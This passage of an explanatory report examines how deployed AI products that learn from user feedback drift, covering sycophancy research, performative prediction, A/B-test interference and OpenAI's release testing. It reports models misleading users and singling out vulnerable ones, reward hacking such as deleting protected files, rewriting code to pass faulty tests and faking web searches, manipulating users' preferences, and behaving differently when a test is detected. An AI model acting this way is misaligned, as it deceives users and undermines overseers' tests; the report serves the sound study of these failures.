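The simulation limits what the experiment can establish about real products. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they describe one set-up, in which users seek advice on harmful choices, as unrealistic. But they found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on people's judgements taught models to mislead those people about factual and coding questions. Paid raters should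 be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the particular rater.

Later evidence from real users supports the weaker conclusion that people reward some replies that may harm them. Researchers haven't shown that a commercial model has learned to single out these users.

### How people rate replies that may harm them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, studied conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, lead them to adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. An example of the last is a chatbot that writes all of a user's romantic messages and tells them when to send each one.

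Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. A language model classified the conversations, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares each group's share of positive ratings with the average for all rated conversations. The middle column covers conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and the last column covers those with signs that the user had adopted the belief or judgement, or had acted.

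| What the conversation could distort | Risk present | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

People who had sent messages that Claude wrote sometimes regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory kept believing it, and a company can't learn from ratings about a mistake the user hasn't recognised.

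These ratings don't prove that people prefer the risky reply to a better one, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all topics, so warmer ratings in conversations about relationships can't fully explain it.

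In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial products do, or to one that did not endorse them.

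People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and one of the two experiments with written scenarios, they were also 13% more inclined to use the model again. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

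The researchers couldn't know who had been right in the real conflicts, so greater confidence there wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the effects were larger in the written scenarios, which came from online posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and left out neutral replies because participants often took them as support. Some of the preference may therefore be for encouragement over criticism, and tactful disagreement might have done better than the blunt reply. Participants also reported whether they meant to return, which is weaker evidence than actual visits.

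Changing the style is unlikely to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like tone and a neutral, machine-like one had about the same effect on how people judged the conflict. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but the advice influenced them just as much. If OpenAI's testers had persuaded the company to fix only HH's tone, the model might have kept endorsing bad ideas in plainer language.

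### Delayed ratings

A company could ask for a rating after the user has had time to see the results. The cooking assistant might ask about a recipe the day after the meal, when one that looked good but tasted bad would no longer earn a thumbs-up.

The low ratings from people who had acted on Claude's advice seem to support this. But Sharma and colleagues identified many of these people from what they wrote in the conversation, including expressions of regret, so the low ratings are partly a result of how the researchers selected the cases. It isn't clear how a random sample of users would change their ratings after a week. Users with false beliefs would probably still be satisfied.

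A delayed signal can also reward the wrong behavior. HH also did well on daily return visits, which take longer to measure than clicks. In Williams and colleagues' conversations about harmful choices, simulated users rated the model after acting on its advice. If the choice led to a pleasant experience in the short term, the model got higher ratings for encouraging it and learned to leave out the risks. A delay helps when the harm appears before the rating and the user connects it with the reply. But waiting also leaves a company like Cursor with older and scarcer data for its updates.

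### Separate rewards for accuracy

Developers can also check replies against something other than the user's opinion. For the booking assistant, a program could compare the statement "your flight is booked" with the tool's response and penalise a mismatch. A false statement would then no longer be rewarded just because the user rated it well. OpenAI believed that its primary reward had restrained sycophancy, which also suggests that a strong independent signal helps.

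But many flattering replies contain no false statement, so an accuracy score can't catch them. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a person who says "I think I did something wrong" and hears "You did what's right for you". A broader reward for good behaviour may not prevent such replies either. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 requests designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing higher-scoring replies did not make this behaviour much more or less common. This is a better result than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it means the reward model gives little protection against the behaviour.

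Williams and colleagues tried to remove harmful conversations from the training data with another language model, GPT-4o-mini. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model switched from falsely confirming bookings to talking people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather. They also added conventional safety examples. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained harmful to vulnerable users. Its scores on standard safety tests improved, however, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the added examples had worked.

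### Limits on the weight of approval

In the invented example, the honest reply wins if approval makes up less than 40% of the total weight. The company also has to apply this limit to the combined weight of all signals that favour agreeable replies, or two small additions can bypass it.

However, no single limit on approval's weight works for every pair of replies. The flattering reply lost 0.2 points of quality and gained 0.3 of approval. A subtler one might lose only 0.05 points of quality for the same gain, so it would beat the honest reply once approval had more than about 14% of the weight. Training tends to find such replies because it tries many variations and reinforces whichever score best. Williams and colleagues' model also varied its behaviour by user, so a limit that works for the average user may not protect the 2%.

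If a company ignored user ratings altogether, it would lose the useful information in a thumbs-down. It could instead investigate when negative ratings surge, but leave ratings out of the reward. That would remove the direct incentive to flatter users, but the model would learn more slowly from complaints that no other signal captures.

A company that limits how much user approval counts in the reward may still select for it after training, by choosing among finished versions based on how often people come back. OpenAI reportedly did this with HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

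## How the loop changes users and its own data

A product that people use every day can change what they want, although a company that counts return visits usually treats its users' preferences as fixed and tries to satisfy them. The product can also drive some users away, and it determines which replies users can react to. Each of these effects can make the company's choices look better than they are.

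### A choice that seems to prove itself right

In an invented example, 60% of the cooking assistant's users prefer chatty recipes (style A) and 40% prefer plain ones (style B). The company gives everyone style A. In each round of retraining, a tenth of the users who still prefer B get used to A and start to prefer it. The share who prefer B falls from 40% to 36% after one round and to 23.6% after five. When the company then surveys its users, 76% prefer A, which seems to confirm the original choice. If the company had given everyone B, the same process would have left 65% of users preferring B, and that choice would have seemed right too.

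The numbers can look similar even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose instead that a tenth of the remaining users who prefer B leave in each round. After five rounds, 60 users who prefer A and about 24 who prefer B are left of every 100 original users, so 72% of those left prefer A. In both cases the log contains no reactions to plain recipes.

The company could have detected the problem with a holdback group, made up of randomly chosen users kept on an older version that mixed the two styles. After five rounds, 60% of this group would still have preferred A, so the product must have caused the rise among everyone else. The company could then have compared the groups' sizes to learn whether people had changed their minds or left. If they had changed their minds, both groups would have kept all their users, but if they had left, the main group would have shrunk by 16%.

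The holdback group can't show whether a change of taste is bad, because some users may have learned to appreciate something good, as people do with spicy food. It is also unclear how much chatbots change people's preferences in practice. Cheng and colleagues tested sycophantic replies only in brief experiments, which don't show what months of use would do.

### Stable models and best models

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When predictions change outcomes in this way, companies often retrain the model on new data, so the researchers asked where repeated retraining leads.

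Let θ stand for a model's weights, ℓ(Z; θ) for its error on a case Z, and D(θ) for the cases that arise when people use that model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would give the same model again:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that it would itself produce:

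θ_PO = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The stability formula keeps the data fixed while the search tries different weights, but the optimality formula lets the data change with the weights.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In a version with invented numbers, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 70% raises the chance to 74%. Retraining then raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and repeated retraining settles at 75%, where the prediction equals the chance of heads. But a prediction of 83% has a lower average squared error, at 0.183 compared with 0.188. That prediction is too high, because the chance of heads is then only 77%, but it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the inaccuracy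 raises it.

"Optimal" therefore means only that the model has the lowest error, which it can achieve partly by making people more predictable. A stable model may be no better for users. The cooking assistant could settle on either style, since nearly everybody would eventually prefer the one they got. The company would never learn from retraining that it could have satisfied everyone from the start by giving each person the style they liked.

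Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the data change only a little when the model does and the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with one lowest point). Under these conditions, stable and optimal models are also close together. The proof doesn't cover large language models, because their error functions don't have this shape.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can work even when the model's influence is strong. Suppose clicks on a recipe depend 10% on its quality and 90% on the prediction, because the app displays recipes with high predictions more prominently. Each round of retraining then sets

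new prediction = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × old prediction.

The gap between prediction and quality shrinks by a tenth each round, so about a tenth of it is left after 22 rounds. If the model's influence is stronger still, a penalty on large predictions keeps them from growing without limit. The predictions are then on the wrong scale, but they still rank the recipes correctly.

However, the ranking can go wrong if the model influences some recipes more than others. Suppose quality contributes 1 point to the better recipe and 0.8 to the worse one, and the prediction feeds back with a strength of 0.5 for the better recipe and 0.75 for the worse. In Hardt's model the predictions settle at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and 0.8/(1 − 0.75) = 3.2, so the worse recipe ranks first. The proof also assumes that every option keeps appearing in the data and that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. The assistant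 that writes only chatty recipes violates the first assumption, and its users' changing tastes may violate the second.

### How training can reward changing the users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. Such changes can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicts. But if a company judges a news recommender by how well it predicts clicks, the recommender can improve its score by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

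Training doesn't necessarily exploit this opportunity. If each update depends only on the current click, the recommender isn't rewarded for changing who visits next week. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this safeguard works, using a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point now but raises it by a full point on the next turn. They trained the program to maximise only the current turn's reward, so it should never have cooperated.

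With basic training methods, the programs almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The programs then often learned to cooperate, although the reward was the same. Copies that cooperated tended to have higher scores when the selection took place, so more of them survived. Another standard method, Q-learning, produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs without selection, so selection isn't the only possible cause.

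They also simulated a news site. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and people came back more often if the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At the same accuracy, above 60%, recommenders from population-based training caused more change. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

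The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This largely worked in the game but not on the simulated news site.

A company may test several versions of a chatbot and keep the one with the most return visits, which is reportedly part of how OpenAI chose its sycophantic GPT‑4o update. Such selection could favour a version that makes its users easier to please, even if training optimises only for the next rating. This is an inference from a small simulation by Krueger and colleagues, who used no language model and built the effects on users into it. The simulation shows that selection can amplify such effects, but not how large they are in real products.

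### Whose preferences count

If a product changes what its users want, the company also has to decide which of their preferences to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant might also have learned in training that soothing her worries about her health makes her happier than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up satisfied with a change that would have horrified her at the start.

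In a second example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. The first theory scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment gets a higher total by converting him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count. The table gives the main difficulty with each.

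| Whose judgement counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It can pay to change users so that they are easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even sooner |
| The user's at the start | The system may resist legitimate changes of mind |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still manipulate them |
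| The user's at each moment, if the system leaves the development of preferences unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The user's right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set of preferences that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the user |
| Every version of the user, who must all find the system at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

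Training on ratings comes closest to the rule that counts the user's judgement at the end, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. Asking Alice beforehand which instruction should win would only give priority to her earlier self, which can also go badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original wishes would make him miserable.

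Optimizing for longer-term results isn't a general solution. It takes into account the harm from clickbait, which eventually makes people trust the product less, but it also gives the system time to influence users in slower ways.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct rule, though they note that people manage to help each other acceptably without one. Their examples are small mathematical models and don't measure how people change. A holdback group could provide some evidence of that change by showing how tastes develop without the new version, but someone would still have to decide which changes are acceptable.

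### Reward hacking without training

A loop can also cause harm while the model's weights stay the same. Suppose an agent posts a message, then writes the next one with people's reactions in its input. Over several rounds, its messages may attract more attention by becoming more offensive. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because the model adapts through the text in its input.

Pan and colleagues (2024) found this behaviour in two older OpenAI models, according to *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). When GPT-4 rewrote tweets to get more engagement, the tweets became more toxic. A GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files so it could finish more of its task.

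Wan and colleagues ran similar tests on these models and two open ones. The tweets tended to become more toxic in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. Toxicity would rise in about half the runs by chance alone, so the GPT-3.5 result is much less striking than the others. In tasks with software tools, the models behaved unsafely in 22% to 33% of runs.

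The researchers then had each model list possible risks before acting and choose among several candidate actions based on both safety and success. With GPT-4, the share of runs with rising toxicity fell to 37%, and the share with unsafe tool use fell from 22% to 7%. But GPT-3.5 supplied the engagement scores and the tools were simulated, so neither loop involved real people.

Programmers' feedback can have a similar effect. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models incorrect test results while the models were writing code. In one case, a model's first program was correct but failed two faulty tests. After seeing one of those failures, the model rewrote the program to pass that test, and the new version failed most of the correct tests. The researchers found this behaviour in open and commercial models, including the newest they tested. Training on examples with wrong feedback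 reduced but didn't eliminate it.

Following a faulty test is a milder failure than deleting protected files, because the model may trust whoever wrote the test. Both studies also predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, so they don't show how often those models fail in these ways. But the loop's structure is common, and YouTube's agents, for example, could adapt to a flawed metric through their journal of past experiments.

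### A/B tests with shared training data

If a company keeps training both versions during an A/B test, each can learn from the other's users. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a video site where the new version recommends more long videos. Users of the new version then produce more data about long videos, and if the site trains its models on everybody's data, this also changes what the old version recommends. The control group then no longer shows what would have happened without the new version.

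This bias can reverse the result. In an invented example, the old cooking assistant satisfies 50% of its users. A new version sometimes suggests untested recipes, which lowers satisfaction by 2 percentage points. But users' reactions to those recipes improve the model, and if everybody had the new version, that improvement would add 6 points. Launching it would therefore raise satisfaction to 54%.

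Only half the users in the test get untested recipes, so suppose their data add 3 points. Both versions train on these data, so the old one reaches 53% and the new one only 51%. The new version looks 2 points worse in the test, although launching it would add 4 points.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, compare three designs that reduce the problem:

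- Each version trains only on its own users' data. In the example, the old version would score 50% and the new one 51%. The test would favour the right version but underestimate the gain, because the new version has only half the data it would have after a launch.
- The company assigns whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to one version. This works if people in different groups like different things, but having fewer independent groups makes the result less precise.
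- The company divides both users and items, so that each version can recommend only its own half of the items. This separates the data more thoroughly but gives each version less to recommend. It has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot that writes its own replies.

Si proposes training each version on all the data, but with different weights. If p is the share of users with the new version and e(x) is the probability that a record like x came from them, the record gets a weight of e(x)/p in training the new version and (1 − e(x))/(1 − p) in training the old one. For example, if the groups are equal and 80% of the records about long videos come from the new version, each such record counts 1.6 times for the new version and 0.4 times for the old one. If the probabilities are accurate, each version trains on the mix of data it would have produced alone. Si tested the method only in simulations,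 and Brennan and colleagues warn that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

In the simulations by Brennan and colleagues, ordinary tests sometimes made users seem to accept recommendations nearly ten times as often as they really did. All three designs reduced this bias, but the best one depended on the algorithms and settings.

They also analysed a live test in which a large recommender promoted recently published content in some countries but not others. In control countries where users had similar interests to those in the treated countries, users also began to see more recent content. This suggests that data from the treated countries influenced recommendations elsewhere, although the comparison between countries wasn't itself randomised.

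This evidence comes from recommenders, so it doesn't show how large the bias is for chatbots. Comparing two finished checkpoints avoids the bias, because neither learns during the test. A product that retrains every few hours on everybody's data is much more exposed to it.

### Keeping variety in the data

Repeated training can also make a model's replies less varied. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot whose training rewarded replies likely to get a "love" reaction. Users had often given that reaction to messages with phrases like "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reward had a moderate weight. With a large weight, it rose to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said "bye" repeatedly. These shares are small, but with the large weight, the next round of data would come from a model that said "bye" in nearly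 four times as many replies.

Rare replies can also disappear by chance if a company trains a model on the output of an earlier version. Suppose the cooking assistant recommends a particular Welsh dish in one reply out of 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of not including it. A new model trained only on a sample without the dish would probably never suggest it, so later samples wouldn't contain it either.

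Fresh human data can counteract this. Hardt considers retraining a language model each round on a mixture of human text and the previous model's output. If 10% is human text, the difference between the model and the human text shrinks by a tenth per round and halves in about seven rounds. If the company instead keeps all its old data and adds the same mixture each round, halving the difference takes on the order of 1,000 rounds, because each new model still trains on the old data.

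These proofs assume unlimited data, so they don't account for rare replies being lost by chance. They also assume that the human text stays the same, but people who read a chatbot's replies every day may start to write like it. A 2023 survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*, describes a more limited result, in which retraining settles down only if the share of generated data is small enough.

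A company can also keep variety in its data by choosing some replies at random. Suppose the cooking assistant uses style A for 90% of its replies and flips a coin between A and B for the other 10%, so that 5% of all replies are in style B. If 60% of users like A and 40% like B, average satisfaction falls only from 60% to 59%. Out of 10,000 replies, about 500 would be in style B, enough to estimate the share of users who like it to within about four percentage points.

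An ordinary A/B test would tend to undervalue this exploration if both groups' models trained on the resulting data, because only one group would experience its drawbacks.

Random replies keep evidence about B in the log, but they don't stop tastes from changing, since users still get A 95% of the time. They also can't show how people would feel about plain recipes after a month. Measuring that requires a test that keeps each user on one style. The company also has to limit what it varies. It can let the assistant choose its tone at random, but not whether to warn people about nuts.

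## Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety evaluation describes one checkpoint running with one system prompt, one set of tools and one set of filters. If an outside evaluator spends two weeks testing a model that its developer updates every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, the developer may have released about 67 newer checkpoints by the end.

Products with slower updates have a similar problem, because several versions can share a name. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a published account of the model's safety tests, labels two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol by month because ChatGPT had moved to the August version while Codex still used July's. Scores can also change between reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, reports that 91.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's messages in simulated conversations about self-harm followed the company's rules. The August card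 reports 83.9% for a model of the same name. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards.

A reported score therefore applies to one version on one test. It is evidence about today's product only if the company tests every new version in the same way and holds back those that do worse. An outside evaluator would have to examine that release process as well as the model. They would need a dated record of which version served which users, including changes to prompts and filters, and access to old versions to rerun tests. They would also need notice of changes, but for a product like Composer that would mean thirty-four notices a week, which would be useless. It would make more sense to let the evaluator run an automated test on every release.

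### The checks before and after a release

A regression test runs each new version on the same questions and compares its score with the previous version's. It catches lost skills, such as the cooking assistant's Welsh, as long as somebody wrote questions in Welsh, but it misses faults that nobody anticipated. With 34 releases a week, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would stop one or two harmless updates every week, and 20 such tests would raise about 34 false alarms. Staff may then loosen the thresholds and let more small losses through.

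Behaviour tests check how the model treats people, such as whether it flatters them or follows a refund policy. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a screen for customer-service agents that simulates 100 conversations in under ten minutes. The screen caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to read them. But any tool that could make changes returned an invented response, so the screen couldn't reveal slow backend systems or unwanted side effects.

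In a shadow run, the new version gets copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's replies. This catches crashes, delays and trouble handling the way real users word their requests. It can't show how users would react to the new replies, and in a chatbot it tests only one reply at a time, because the user's next message responds to the old version.

*Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the rollout of a new search model on Roblox, a platform for user-made games. The model turns a search such as "new driving simulators to play with friends" into a plan with an intent, filters and several extra searches. In a week-long shadow run, half the requests took under 200 milliseconds, 99% took under 400, and none failed. The system reused stored answers, so searches that nobody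 had made before may have taken longer.

Those figures would probably have missed a fault that the team had seen in training. The reward left out any score that didn't apply, so one version learned to write fewer extra searches and to label more queries as needing no search. That version might have looked fast and reliable in a shadow run.

A small A/B test also measures how users react. Roblox first turned on only the extra searches. For four days, 10% of traffic got the new searches and another 10% was the control group. The number of games that each user found through search and played for more than a minimum time rose by 0.34% (p < 0.001). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval no wider than about 0.14% to 0.54%, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. But the test was too short to cover a full week or show whether the gain lasts. Releasing one part at a time makes a fault easier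 to trace, but parts that work well separately may interfere with each other, so Roblox will also need to test them together.

A gradual release then extends the new version to more users in stages, which can catch rare faults and those that appear only under heavy load. If a fault occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a test with 20,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of containing one, while a stage with 500,000 would almost certainly contain several. But each stage has to last long enough for somebody to notice a fault. OpenAI extended its faulty GPT‑4o update to everybody within two days, before staff were sure that anything was wrong.

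After a release, OpenAI uses AI judges to examine live conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It has found that these conversations are about twice as likely to contain replies that break its rules for model behaviour. This is a sensible way to find replies that annoy people, but it can miss flattery, which tends to improve their mood. A random sample of conversations would include those cases too, but would require reading many more conversations.

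If monitoring reveals a fault, the company can limit how long it lasts by rolling back to an older version, provided it kept a sound one. A rollback can't undo an email that an agent has sent or advice that a user has followed. In a product that learns from its users, the faulty version also leaves conversations in the training log and notes in the memory stored for each user. Unless the company removes them, the model may learn the fault again in the next update.

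### Small losses that add up

Suppose the cooking assistant scores 90% on a regression test, and the company accepts any update that scores no more than 0.5 points below the previous version. If twenty updates in a row each lower the score by 0.5 points, they all pass, but the score falls to 80%. With a release every five hours, this takes just over four days.

A stricter limit on each update would take many questions to enforce. By the sample-size rule, reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 89.5% takes about 57,600 questions per version, whereas a fall of ten points takes about 144. Comparing every update with a fixed reference version is easier. If the company allows a total loss of 2 points from that reference, the first four updates pass and the fifth fails. Detecting a 2-point loss takes about 3,600 questions.

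The company has to rerun the reference version whenever it changes the questions or the grader. It should also compare separate scores for Welsh, allergies and other small areas, since an improvement in English could hide losses there. If staff replace the reference each time an update fails, the drift starts again.

OpenAI's May card may contain a real example. On difficult requests for sexual content involving minors, four successive models avoided disallowed replies in 92.4%, 90.8%, 84.5% and 81.0% of cases. OpenAI tested the newest model only against its immediate predecessor and reported no significant difference, but the total fall was 11.4 points. Some of this fall could be chance, which is hard to judge because the card doesn't give the number of cases. OpenAI also deliberately chose hard cases, so the scores don't show how often disallowed replies occur in ordinary use. The decline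 didn't continue. In the August card, an updated version of GPT‑5.5 Instant from May scored 99.1% and the new GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 92.2%.

### Effects that take months

Regression tests measure a model's replies, but developers can measure the combined effect of many updates on users by comparing people on the current version with a holdback group, who stay on an older one. Suppose 20 A/B tests each found that an update made people cook 0.5% more often, which suggests a total gain of about 10%. If people on the current version cook only 4% more often than the holdback group, some of those gains were due to chance, faded, or overlapped with others.

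The company sometimes has to change the old version. If that version gives dangerous advice about allergies, the company has to fix it, and the comparison then no longer includes the benefit of that fix. The company can start a new holdback group every few months so that nobody stays on an old version for long, but each group then measures only a few months of change.

A company that releases several checkpoints a day can't wait for these results, so it has to predict long-term effects from early measures. It might look at past experiments and find that updates that raised saved recipes by 1% in the first week raised the number of users after six months by 0.5%. This prediction works for a new update only if it affects people in the same way as the earlier ones. If the earlier updates improved the recipes, and the new one just makes them look more appetising, first-week saves will rise but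 people may still leave.

Doctors made this mistake when they gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting the patients to live longer. A large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. In its first statement on GPT‑4o, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI conceded that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". Results from holdback groups can show which early measures have predicted later outcomes well, but only for the kinds of update the company has already tried.

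### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

OpenAI said it would let behavioural faults block a launch, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also proposed an opt-in trial stage.

OpenAI published its first results in the *GPT-5 System Card* in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT‑4o to 0.052 for the main GPT‑5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the lower score may partly show that the model had learned to score well with the grader. The A/B tests are better evidence, although OpenAI called their results preliminary.

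That October, OpenAI published tests comparing the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that undesirable replies to people in distress had fallen by 65% to 80%. Outside evaluators need roughly this kind of version record. The same month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the company brought back a warmer tone that users had missed, which is a good reason to repeat such tests.

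OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol in August 2026 despite conflicting test results on self-harm. In difficult simulated conversations, the share of messages that followed the rules fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share that broke them tripled. The fall was statistically significant. OpenAI noted that its online tests had found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm.

The online tests looked for bad replies directly and didn't rely on whether users liked the model, so this wasn't a repeat of April 2025. The conversations in the offline test were also deliberately hard. But a small live test can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, detecting even a doubling of that rate takes about 160,000 conversations per group, and OpenAI doesn't report in the card how many it checked. In both the May and August cards, OpenAI promises to investigate why the offline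 and online results disagree.

These accounts mostly report measurements of the models. A model can become less sycophantic because its training improved, so the accounts don't establish that the new process would have stopped the April update. OpenAI has since moved one check even earlier. It says GPT‑6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally.

### Tests built from real conversations

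Replaying old conversations can make offline tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts how many replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses these counts as a forecast, which it can check after the release.

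OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least that much, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

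For GPT‑5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, was 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7). The conversations weren't the main problem, because GPT‑5.4 behaved differently in the test than in the live product even when it replayed its own conversations. This was probably because the test ran the model through different software.

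Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt and in what people asked may explain part of this. A test can therefore become out of date even if the model's weights stay the same.

Replaying conversations also makes tests harder for models to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT‑5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones. A model that behaves better when it detects a test should have less opportunity to do so. But OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs tests that search for rare dangers.

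The drawback is that a company reuses people's private conversations. OpenAI included only users who allow it to use their chats to improve its models, automatically removed identifying details and published only totals. But a conversation about a rare illness or a family dispute may identify somebody even without a name. And if people with sensitive problems are more likely to refuse permission, the test will miss the faults that affect them.

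The need for a fixed reference also conflicts with privacy, because a permanent test set means keeping old conversations indefinitely. The company could instead draw a new sample for each test, run both the reference version and the new version on it, and then delete the sample. Newer conversations may also give better forecasts.

Outsiders have no such sample. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. Their estimates of how often models misbehave were, on average, within a factor of about three of the real rates. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which made it especially hard to detect when the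 model was hiding its uncertainty.

### Testing the whole loop

All these checks examine a version that already exists. A company could also test the training process itself on simulated users. Language models would play people who ask for recipes, react to the answers and sometimes leave. The system would train on those reactions and release new checkpoints to the simulated users for, say, 50 rounds. Staff could make some of these users trolls and have others reward flattery, then see whether the checks stop the loop before it does harm.

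The value of such a test depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and differed less from one another. They gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong, and many rated the agent more favourably than people did.

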